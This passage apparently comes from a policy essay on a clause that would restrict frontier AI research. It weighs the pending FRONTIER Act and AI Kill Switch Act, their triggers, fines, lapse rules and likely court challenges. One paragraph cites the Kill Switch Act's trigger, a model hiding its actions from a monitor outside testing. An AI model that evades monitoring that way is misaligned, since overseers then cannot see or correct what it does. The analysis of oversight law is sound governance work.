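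Congress would therefore have to act. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about licensing AI models, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They also warn that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. A regulator that had to consult the public before changing a floor from 90% to 70% might still be consulting when the probation period ended. The law should therefore let it adopt all the rungs at once and move companies between them by order.

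#### What the pending bills would add

On 23 July, two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick in June introduced the bills mentioned above. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in September. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January unless they pass first, so supporters would probably have to reintroduce them before a clause like this one could take effect in March.

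The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict the development or internal use of a model, which is close to a power over research. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. That answers one of the questions in the June letter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that licensed verifiers could access the largest developers' records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

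But under the bill, unlike item 5, the restriction lapses unless somebody renews it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. If the Secretary had restricted the fast company on 30 June, the provisional order would have ended by 14 August and a final order by 12 November. Officials would have to justify the restriction again every three months, and if they didn't, it would end without the company having to do anything.

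The trigger is also much narrower. The Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Some severe incidents might qualify, but two bad readings on research speed would not. The bill would also be the only route for federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so a later law creating a snap-back on that ground would have to refer to the bill expressly.

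The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold, since a model that hid its actions from a monitor outside a test would be enough. It would let Homeland Security order a proportionate response, and officials would check compliance by audit or inspection. But the actions it lists, such as cutting off users or shutting a model down, are aimed at models in service, so a company could obey such an order and carry on with other research.

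The fines in both bills would be modest for the largest companies. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the other bill, while Anthropic took in about $185 million a day last quarter. Only the FRONTIER Act includes prison sentences, of up to ten years for wilful violations, and these would probably worry executives more.

#### Objections in court

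The lapse rule conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. Under the Act, if a company applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. A court would probably treat permission to stay on a lighter rung as a licence, so the permission would continue for as long as the regulator delayed its decision. The Act also usually requires an agency to give notice and a chance to comply before it withdraws a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Congress would need to exempt the clause from both rules.

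Mark and Scher think that constitutional claims to fair procedure pose little threat to licensing, but they advise regulators to define what a company is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Granting permission for 90 days at a time does this well, because the company is never promised more. Binding the government to a private auditor's reading could be harder to defend, since courts are wary of private bodies exercising public power. Letting the agency overrule the auditor would help, and the appeal in item 6 already allows that.

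Free speech matters less here than it would for a ban on publishing. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware and probably protects algorithms but not weights, so a compute floor should be the safest part of the clause. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing system anyway. A regulator would face serious difficulty if it tried to contain retained progress by forbidding researchers to publish what they had learned. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify one.

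A company could also accept the clause by contract, with auditors, limits, automatic snap-backs and a bond held by a third party. This would require no new law, and the AI Futures Project thinks voluntary slowing may be feasible. But a contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and a joint agreement among rivals to limit research could run into antitrust law. Wells Fargo also consented to its growth cap, but the Federal Reserve could have imposed one without its consent.
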